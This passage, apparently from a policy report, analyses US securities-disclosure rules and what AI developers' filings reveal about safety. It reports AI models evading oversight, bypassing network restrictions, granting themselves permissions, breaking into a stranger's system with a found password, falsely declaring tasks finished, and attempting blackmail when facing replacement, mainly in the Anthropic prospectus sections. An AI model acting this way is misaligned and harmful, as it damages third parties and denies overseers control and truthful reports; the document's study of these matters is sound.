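Defenders of legal bonding can also say that *Morrison* tested the wrong thing, because public enforcement may bind companies more strongly than private lawsuits do. Congress restored public enforcement almost immediately by confirming in the Dodd-Frank Act that American courts can hear SEC and Justice Department cases about fraud sufficiently connected to the United States. Class actions can also still be large without foreign buyers. Petrobras, the Brazilian state oil company, agreed in 2018 to pay investors $2.95 billion over a corruption scandal. Doidge, Karolyi and three colleagues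 argued in 2009 that American law and enforcement restrain controlling shareholders more than scrutiny by analysts does. They had found that companies were less likely to list in the United States if their controlling shareholders had more to gain from running them for private benefit, evidently because those shareholders expected a listing to restrict them.

The defenders seem right that the *Morrison* study can't rule out public enforcement, and the critics that class actions do little on their own. A listing probably binds a company somewhat, through a mixture of law and reputation that nobody has separated, and it binds more tightly when the company can't leave.

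Many foreign companies no longer have a main listing outside the United States. The SEC reported in its *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025) that most foreign companies filing its standard foreign annual report trade almost entirely there. *Morrison* hardly helps these companies, because nearly all their investors bought in New York. They also can't use the easier exit under Rule 12h-6, because they have no main market abroad. A developer listed only in New York would therefore be more tightly bound than most companies in either study, though its founders could still take it private by buying out the other shareholders.

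### What a New York listing involves in 2026

Most listed foreign companies count as foreign private issuers. A company registered abroad has this status unless Americans hold more than half its voting shares and it has a strong practical link to the United States, such as having most of its assets or its management there. Foreign private issuers have lighter duties, which the SEC designed on the assumption that most of these companies would also face meaningful rules at home.

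| | American company | Foreign private issuer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual report | Within 60 to 90 days of the year's end | Within four months |
| Quarterly reports | Three a year; the SEC has proposed allowing one half-yearly report instead | None |
| Important events between reports | Must file for a list of events, mostly within four business days | Must pass on what it publishes, or has to publish, elsewhere |
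| Share dealings by directors and officers | Reported | Reported since 2026, with exceptions |
| Rules on shareholder votes | Apply | Don't apply |
| Liability for false statements | Full | Full |

For a developer from a weak home, the third row is the most important. A foreign private issuer reports important events to the SEC on Form 6-K, which covers information that the company publishes under its home law, gives to a stock exchange that makes it public, or sends to its shareholders. If its home law doesn't require a public report of a safety incident, the company usually doesn't have to report the incident on Form 6-K either. A confidential report to the home regulator doesn't count as publication.

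The listing adds most in the last row. A company that sells new shares to the American public files a registration statement, which includes its prospectus. If the filing contains a materially false statement, or leaves out a material fact that the rules require, investors can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care.

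Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud, covers later statements, including press releases. Investors suing under it must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The chief executive and finance chief must also personally certify the annual report. Tips can raise the chance of discovery, and the SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. An engineer outside the United States can claim an award, but in *Liu v. Siemens* (2014) a federal appeals court refused to apply the law's protection against retaliation to a Siemens employee in China.

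Collecting a penalty can be harder than winning the case. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted in 2020 that employees had invented sales, and the SEC announced a $180 million penalty. The settlement let Luckin count payments to its investors towards that sum, but Chinese authorities had to approve any transfer of the money out of China. A company has a reason to pay as long as it wants American capital, but it may lose that reason if it stops seeking it.

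The SEC has begun to reconsider whether foreign companies should keep their lighter duties. In the concept release, it noted that some of their home jurisdictions now rely mainly on American rules to regulate them. In those cases, neither country applies a full set of rules. Possible changes include requiring a minimum amount of trading abroad, a listing on a major foreign exchange, or a home regime that the SEC considers good enough. The SEC planned to propose a rule in October 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent SEC Updates Affecting Foreign Private Issuers*, but no proposal had appeared by early December.

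Directors and officers of foreign private issuers must now report their holdings and trades in the company's shares, unless they are exempt because their home country has similar rules, according to Becker's *SEC Adopts Final Rules for HIFA Act*. If a founder sold shares shortly before a safety failure became public, the reports would reveal the sale, which is useful evidence of intent.

The SEC has also proposed to loosen the rules that foreign companies would face if they lost their special status. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes a proposal to require full disclosure only from companies above a $2 billion threshold and to give newly listed companies at least five years of lighter duties. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that about 81% of American registrants could then leave risk factors out of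 their regular reports. Companies normally disclose safety problems among their risk factors, so a developer that lost its foreign status might disclose little more than before.

Companies may also be able to avoid class actions by contract. In September 2025 the SEC voted 3–1 to stop treating mandatory arbitration as a reason to hold up a company's listing documents, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Policy Statement Permitting Arbitration Clauses in Registration Statements* (2025). Arbitration is private, and these clauses usually prevent investors from suing as a group. Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC Revisits Mandatory Arbitration Provision in Registration Statements* warns that state laws, including recent amendments in Delaware, may restrict them. But Delaware's company law doesn't govern a company registered in Singapore or the Cayman Islands, so a foreign developer might escape the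 lawsuits that are supposed to bind it more easily than an American one. *Morrison* suggests that the loss of class actions might not matter much to investors, but arbitration would also keep the company's internal documents out of public court files.

A foreign listing could become more attractive to Chinese developers. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed to ban Americans from a wide range of private investments in Chinese AI companies, however limited those companies' models are. The proposal keeps an exception for publicly traded securities, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). Chinese developers would then have fewer ways to raise American money privately. They would still need China's consent to list abroad. The ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York in 2021 without full support at home. Chinese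 regulators opened an investigation days later, and it delisted within a year.

### Which safety facts matter to investors

Securities law requires accuracy about material facts, the ones a reasonable investor would care about. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts decide whether a possible event is material by weighing both its probability and its size. A small chance of a disaster that would destroy the company can therefore be material.

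Safety facts are sometimes clearly material to investors. Matrixx, which sold a cold remedy, received reports that a few users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the cases were too few to be statistically significant, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the reports could still be material, since the remedy was the company's main product. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges over its 737 MAX. After the first of two fatal crashes, Boeing had said in a press release that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it already knew that a flight-control system posed a safety problem.

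A company can lawfully keep many material facts to itself. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements. Investors must identify a statement by the company that the missing fact made misleading. For example, a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for describing privacy problems as risks that might happen when it allegedly already knew of a flaw in Google+, Google's former social network. Courts usually dismiss claims about vague phrases like "safety is our priority", because no reasonable investor relies on them.

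Applied to a listed AI developer that is a foreign private issuer, these rules probably give the following results.

| Safety fact | Does the listing reach it? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prospectus says that outside experts tested the model, but they didn't | Probably | It is a specific false statement, and investors needn't prove intent |
| Somebody steals the weights of the company's best-selling model | Often | Rivals could copy the product, so silence can make statements about security or competition misleading |
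| A large market threatens to ban the model | Often | The company could lose much of its revenue |
| A test shows that an unreleased model could help novices make biological weapons | Rarely | It doesn't affect sales unless the release is delayed or the company has said otherwise |
| A model escapes a test and damages a small foreign company | Rarely | The damage is trivial compared with the developer's value |
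| Engineers notice a near miss and fix it | Almost never | Nobody has a claim and no revenue is at risk |

Safety regulators most want to know the facts in the lower half of the table. The studies of cross-listed companies examined share prices, earnings and auditors, which concern investors' money. None measured disclosure of the facts regulators want, so even a strong result in favour of bonding would be weak evidence that a foreign listing leads companies to disclose near misses.

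Weak liability at home also makes safety facts less material to investors. Suppose a flaw in a model has caused $500 million of harm and the developer earns a profit of $1 billion a year. If the victims can sue effectively and have a 60% chance of recovering everything, the developer can expect to pay $300 million, or 30% of its annual profit, and investors would want to know. If the only courts the victims can use give them a 1% chance, the expected cost is $5 million, or 0.5% of profit, and the company's lawyers could reasonably call the flaw immaterial. Listing rules penalize a company for hiding its liabilities, so they have less effect where harm creates few liabilities.

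Other jurisdictions can make up some of the difference. A developer that sells in the EU risks large fines there, and that risk is material wherever the company is based. A strict home regulator can also create a material risk. Investors sued Alibaba after its 2014 listing in New York, alleging that it had concealed a warning Chinese officials gave it a few months before the listing about fake goods on its websites. Alibaba settled for $250 million in 2019 and denied wrongdoing. Chinese officials had created the financial risk, and American law let investors sue over the alleged silence about it. No binding national rule in China had covered extreme AI risks by mid-2026, so officials there would be less likely to issue such a warning about an Alibaba model with a dangerous ability.

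Tarn, the imaginary developer in Canada whose model copied a stranger's records during a test, would be a foreign private issuer if it listed in New York. The incident would probably be too small to be material, so Tarn would not have to report it to the SEC unless it had to publish it somewhere else. But if Tarn's next annual report said that its tests always run in isolated environments, the managers who signed it would be certifying something they knew to be false. Tarn's lawyers would probably delete the sentence. An insurer could ask Tarn to restore it and learn from the response.

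## Reading the safety risks in AI companies' securities filings

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial share sale on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). As an American company, it must give investors quarterly reports and prompt notice of important events. A foreign issuer like Tarn would not have to meet most of these requirements. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June. Anyone can read what both companies tell investors about their models, but the filings are hundreds of pages long, and lawyers wrote many of the safety passages mainly to prevent lawsuits.

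### Where to look

The "Risk Factors" section of a company's filing lists what could make its shares a bad investment. Most safety content appears in this section because the SEC has declined to write disclosure rules for AI and relies on the general test of materiality. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also provide a summary of no more than two pages.

| Filing | When | Where safety may appear |
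| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospectus (Form S-1) | Before the first public share sale | Risk factors, soon after the opening summary; legal proceedings |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Once a year | Item 1A for risk factors, Item 3 for lawsuits |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | Three times a year | Part II, Item 1A, for material changes to the risk factors |
| Current report (Form 8-K) | Mostly within four business days | Item 1.05, for material cyberattacks |
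| Foreign company's annual report (Form 20-F) | Once a year | Item 3.D for risk factors |

Item 1.05 concerns attacks on the company's own systems. It would apply if someone stole model weights and the theft mattered to investors, but not if the company's model broke into somebody else's network.

### Warnings and events

Most sentences in a risk section describe what may happen. Microsoft warned in 2018 that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which is true of any company that uses AI. Tesla was more informative in 2021, when it wrote that its cars "have been involved" in accidents that kill or injure people and that it expected more of them. Tesla thereby admitted that such accidents had happened, but did not say when or how often. Both quotations are from the collection that *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compiled from companies' filings.

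A sentence reports an event if it contains something a reader could check, such as a date, a product, a regulator's name or an amount of money. If a competitor could paste the sentence into its own filing unchanged, it probably doesn't report an event.

A warning can also mislead if the event has already happened. Facebook learned in 2015 that data on its users had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. For more than two years, it told investors only that someone might misuse such data. It paid $100 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges. Investors also sued, and in 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states let their claims go ahead. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

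The same appeals court had ruled against Alphabet in 2021, in a case over a flaw in Google+ that had exposed users' private data for three years. An internal memo warned that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. Alphabet then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. Google had already fixed the flaw, but the court held that the fix didn't remove the consequences for a business that depends on users' trust. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

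Suppose an AI developer warns that its models "could" gain access to other companies' computers when they already have. In California, where most large American developers are headquartered, investors could argue that the warning misled them, even if the developer had since repaired its test environment. They would still have to show that the event was material. Allmendinger and colleagues note that other appeals courts apply the rule more narrowly. A cautious lawyer would write that models "have gained access, and may again", which avoids the problem without giving any detail.

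Meta's filings show how little a company may change its risk disclosures after an incident. In April 2026 hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into handing over Instagram accounts. The company's January annual report had already warned of attacks on its AI systems and of problems with AI agents. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Meta made only general changes to this wording in its next report. That isn't necessarily unlawful, because a few stolen accounts may not matter to investors in a company of Meta's size.

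### How often filings cover what goes wrong

Allmendinger and colleagues measured how often companies warn of the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used a system involved in at least one of the incidents. They used Claude models to sort the incidents and the filings' risk factors into the same 24 types of risk. The main model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92 for a sample of incidents and 0.89 for a sample of filing passages, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

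For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. The company disclosed the type of risk both times in 845 of these, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in 7. In the other 950, half the total, the company never disclosed it.

When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, Alphabet's filings already contained a warning about harmful AI content. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a kind of harm that Alphabet's filings did not cover before or afterwards.

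| Kind of harm | Incidents | Never disclosed | Earlier | More recently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 33% | 61% in 2016–19 | 19% in 2024–26 |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean groups | 203 | 60% | 85% before 2024 | 3% since |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 169 | 98% | 99% before 2024 | 96% since |
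| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% | 68% in 2022 | 26% in early 2026 |

Companies reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%), and in another 23 they rewrote a risk factor to mention the product, technology or harm involved.

The improvement since 2022 is smaller than the last row suggests. The number of undisclosed incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter, while the number of disclosed ones rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in early 2026. The main change was that companies added warnings after ChatGPT came out. The share of companies warning of some harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of first-time warnings came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company, so companies seem to have reacted much more to the general excitement about AI than to their own failures.

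The study also counts vague warnings as disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues had two models reread 94 disclosed incidents beside the matching passages, and each model classified 89 of the passages as describing the kind of harm that occurred. But nearly half of the 94 passages were about the company's AI in general. For example, the study counted Microsoft's warning about flawed algorithms as covering false statements by its Bing chatbot.

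Several checks support the gap between system failures and harms to society. Companies disclosed 1% of the harms to society in advance, compared with the roughly 29% they would have disclosed by warning about a random mixture of risks. The gap was almost as wide within the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds. However, the result depends on how finely one divides the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of harms to society that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, partly because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then also counts as a warning about damage to the news media and other sources of public information. The overall undisclosed share falls only from 50% to 42%.

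Allmendinger and colleagues think companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. For example, people can claim compensation for a privacy violation, but no single person can sue over damage to a country's press. Their data fit this explanation, and so does the rule that weak liability makes harm less material to investors. However, they observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost, so some companies may have hidden real costs.

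Company size also affects disclosure. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of 72, perhaps because a single incident is too small to affect investors in companies that large. If so, as a frontier developer grows, its filings may become less informative about individual failures.

The biggest limit for judging frontier developers is that about three quarters of the incidents (6,771 of 9,001) involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The databases also depend on news coverage, so they omit unreported events, including most laboratory near misses. Anthropic and X, the social network that SpaceX now owns, were among the private companies most often involved. Both have since come under the SEC's rules, so their prospectuses are the natural next documents to read.

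### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, and it published its prospectus on 26 October. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Length is weak evidence of candour, because a company risks almost nothing by adding a warning but can be sued for omitting one.

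Anthropic did more than warn investors about misaligned behaviour, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company told investors that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate and oversee them. Anthropic also admitted that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models inside or outside the company. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that it acknowledged that models had got around network restrictions, given themselves permissions and declared tasks finished without checking the results.

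Readers should check the original document because press accounts of its wording on self-preservation differ. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* described a September draft and reported that models "could" resist being shut down or behave in ways resembling blackmail. Diario Popular described the October version and reported that Anthropic had already observed such behaviour. Either the company changed the text or the journalists paraphrased it differently. Under the Facebook ruling, the difference between possible and observed behaviour could matter.

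Anthropic described its testing incidents on page 48. Four models reached outside computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One early model, stuck on an impossible task, found a password and used it to become an administrator of a stranger's system. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened a person's private data. Anthropic told everyone affected and found no sign that the models had tried to escape oversight. Probably only some of these details were new, because the cause, a testing partner's mistake, matches the episode that Anthropic announced on 30 July, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls the failures previously undisclosed.

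The most important new fact seems to be that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next major model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft (p. 52). Neither SB 53 nor the EU's incident rules clearly require a developer to report such a delay. It matters to investors because it postpones revenue, so the materiality standard led to the disclosure of a safety fact that would not have come out under AI law.

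Anthropic warned that people could sue it for harm its models cause and that its insurance might not be enough. Losses from a catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so the victims of an ordinary failure could collect. But it had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, and after a very large failure those obligations would compete with victims' claims for the company's money.

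The account of government action in Anthropic's draft prospectus is a good example of reporting actual events. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) found that the draft named the president's February order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, and the June export restrictions that led the company to switch off two models for every customer. On foreign regulation, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a more general warning that AI laws are changing quickly in many jurisdictions. By then, the EU's AI Office had sent Anthropic formal requests about its testing incidents. Readers can check whether the company reported those requests as an event by searching the prospectus for the AI Office by name.

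### The prospectus and the system cards

Anthropic's system cards had already covered much of the material on misaligned behaviour, with numbers. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair. In one version of the test, it attempted blackmail 84% of the time. The investor warnings described in the press mention blackmail but give no rate, model or scenario, so a safety specialist learns more from the cards.

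The prospectus covers matters that a system card leaves out, such as insurance, delays and dependence on a few customers. It also covers some harms to users more broadly than the state laws do. The New Republic quotes Anthropic telling investors that the effects of regular use on mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood", and points out that SB 53 and New York's law were written for catastrophes.

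Still, the materiality standard let the September draft omit at least one number that outsiders would like. The draft described safety work as expensive but gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times. That same month, Anthropic had voluntarily published an estimate that safety took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week.

Critics disagree about how frank the document is. Much of the press treated its mention of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" as extraordinary. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, argued after a close reading that it played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment as an ordinary business problem. Both reactions are reasonable. Few companies warn investors about human extinction, but a company must explain in a risk factor how something would hurt its shares, so even a catastrophe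 sounds like a threat to revenue.

### SpaceX's prospectus

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from June 2026, is most specific about legal trouble. The company reported that the Irish privacy regulator had opened a large inquiry in February into how its chatbot, Grok, uses Europeans' personal data, and that the US Federal Trade Commission was asking about chatbots that act as companions to children. It disclosed investigations and class actions over claims that people had used its AI products to make sexual images of others without their consent, including images representing children. It also said that regulators had cut off its access to some markets in the past, presumably referring to Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked Grok in January.

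SpaceX also warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry a greater risk of explicit or abusive content. Few companies describe so plainly how a feature they sell might get them sued. But the same part of the document covers models deceiving people only with the words "AI deception" in a long list of risks.

The two companies' disclosures follow their liabilities quite closely. xAI's AI products had harmed identifiable people, who complained to regulators and courts, and SpaceX named many of the resulting cases. Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic described how. Neither prospectus reliably shows which developer has the more dangerous models.

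SpaceX named the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws as possible sources of cost and delay. Such passages can help a regulator see which rules a developer's lawyers take seriously, but they are weak evidence because naming a law takes little effort.

### Chinese developers in Hong Kong

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their most publicized legal risks before listing came from the United States. The US government had put Zhipu on its export blacklist a year earlier, and Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had sued MiniMax in California over copyright. Such events are specific, public and expensive, so a Hong Kong prospectus must address them if they are material, as an American one must.

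The rules are less likely to make companies disclose safety failures. A company listed in Hong Kong must announce information that would significantly affect its share price. This is close to the American test, and a near miss in a laboratory would rarely meet it. Chinese law also gives the two companies little liability for extreme risks, so they have little such liability to disclose. Z.ai had still not published a safety framework five months after listing.

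A Hong Kong prospectus normally has a chapter, in English and Chinese, on the laws that govern the business. For a foreign regulator, that chapter may be the easiest public guide to what a Chinese developer has to register with or submit to officials at home, though the submissions stay confidential.

Hong Kong investors have no American-style class actions and rely mainly on the securities regulator, which can act forcefully when it can freeze the money. After Hontex, a mainland fabric maker, listed in 2009 with a false prospectus, the regulator froze most of the proceeds and in 2012 obtained an order requiring the company to offer about HK$1 billion to buy back its shares. That remedy would be much harder to carry out once an AI developer had spent the money on chips in mainland China.

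### What going public added

Much of what Anthropic told investors about safety was already public.

| In Anthropic's prospectus | Warning or event | Known before? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models reached outside systems during tests | Event | Yes, though perhaps not every detail |
| Training of a new model delayed for over a month | Event | Apparently not |
| Models may resist shutdown or attempt blackmail | Accounts of the wording differ | Yes, from system cards |
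| Export restrictions led it to switch off two models | Event | Yes |
| Insurance might not cover a catastrophe | Warning | Not from system cards |

The legal force of the statements changed more than their content. Buyers in the offering have up to three years to sue over a material falsehood in the prospectus, even an unintended one. Readers of a system card have no comparable right, although investors can now sue over a card if it contains a deliberately or recklessly false statement that affected the share price.

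Once a company is listed, securities law also covers what its executives say. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A court would probably find that promise too vague to enforce. A false statement that every model had passed a named test before release would carry much greater legal risk.

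Ordinary shareholders have little say over what Anthropic does about safety. The founders' single share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders can still put pressure on the company by selling, as investors in mining companies did after those companies' safety records appeared in financial reports. Investors showed no alarm at first. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, even though the filing had 93 pages of risks.

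Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. From late December, the SEC can publish its staff's letters about the prospectus, which may show whether officials asked for more detail on any safety risk. If the European Commission has opened its planned proceedings over the testing incidents by March, the annual report will be the first good test of whether Anthropic names a foreign safety investigation or only gives a general warning about regulation.
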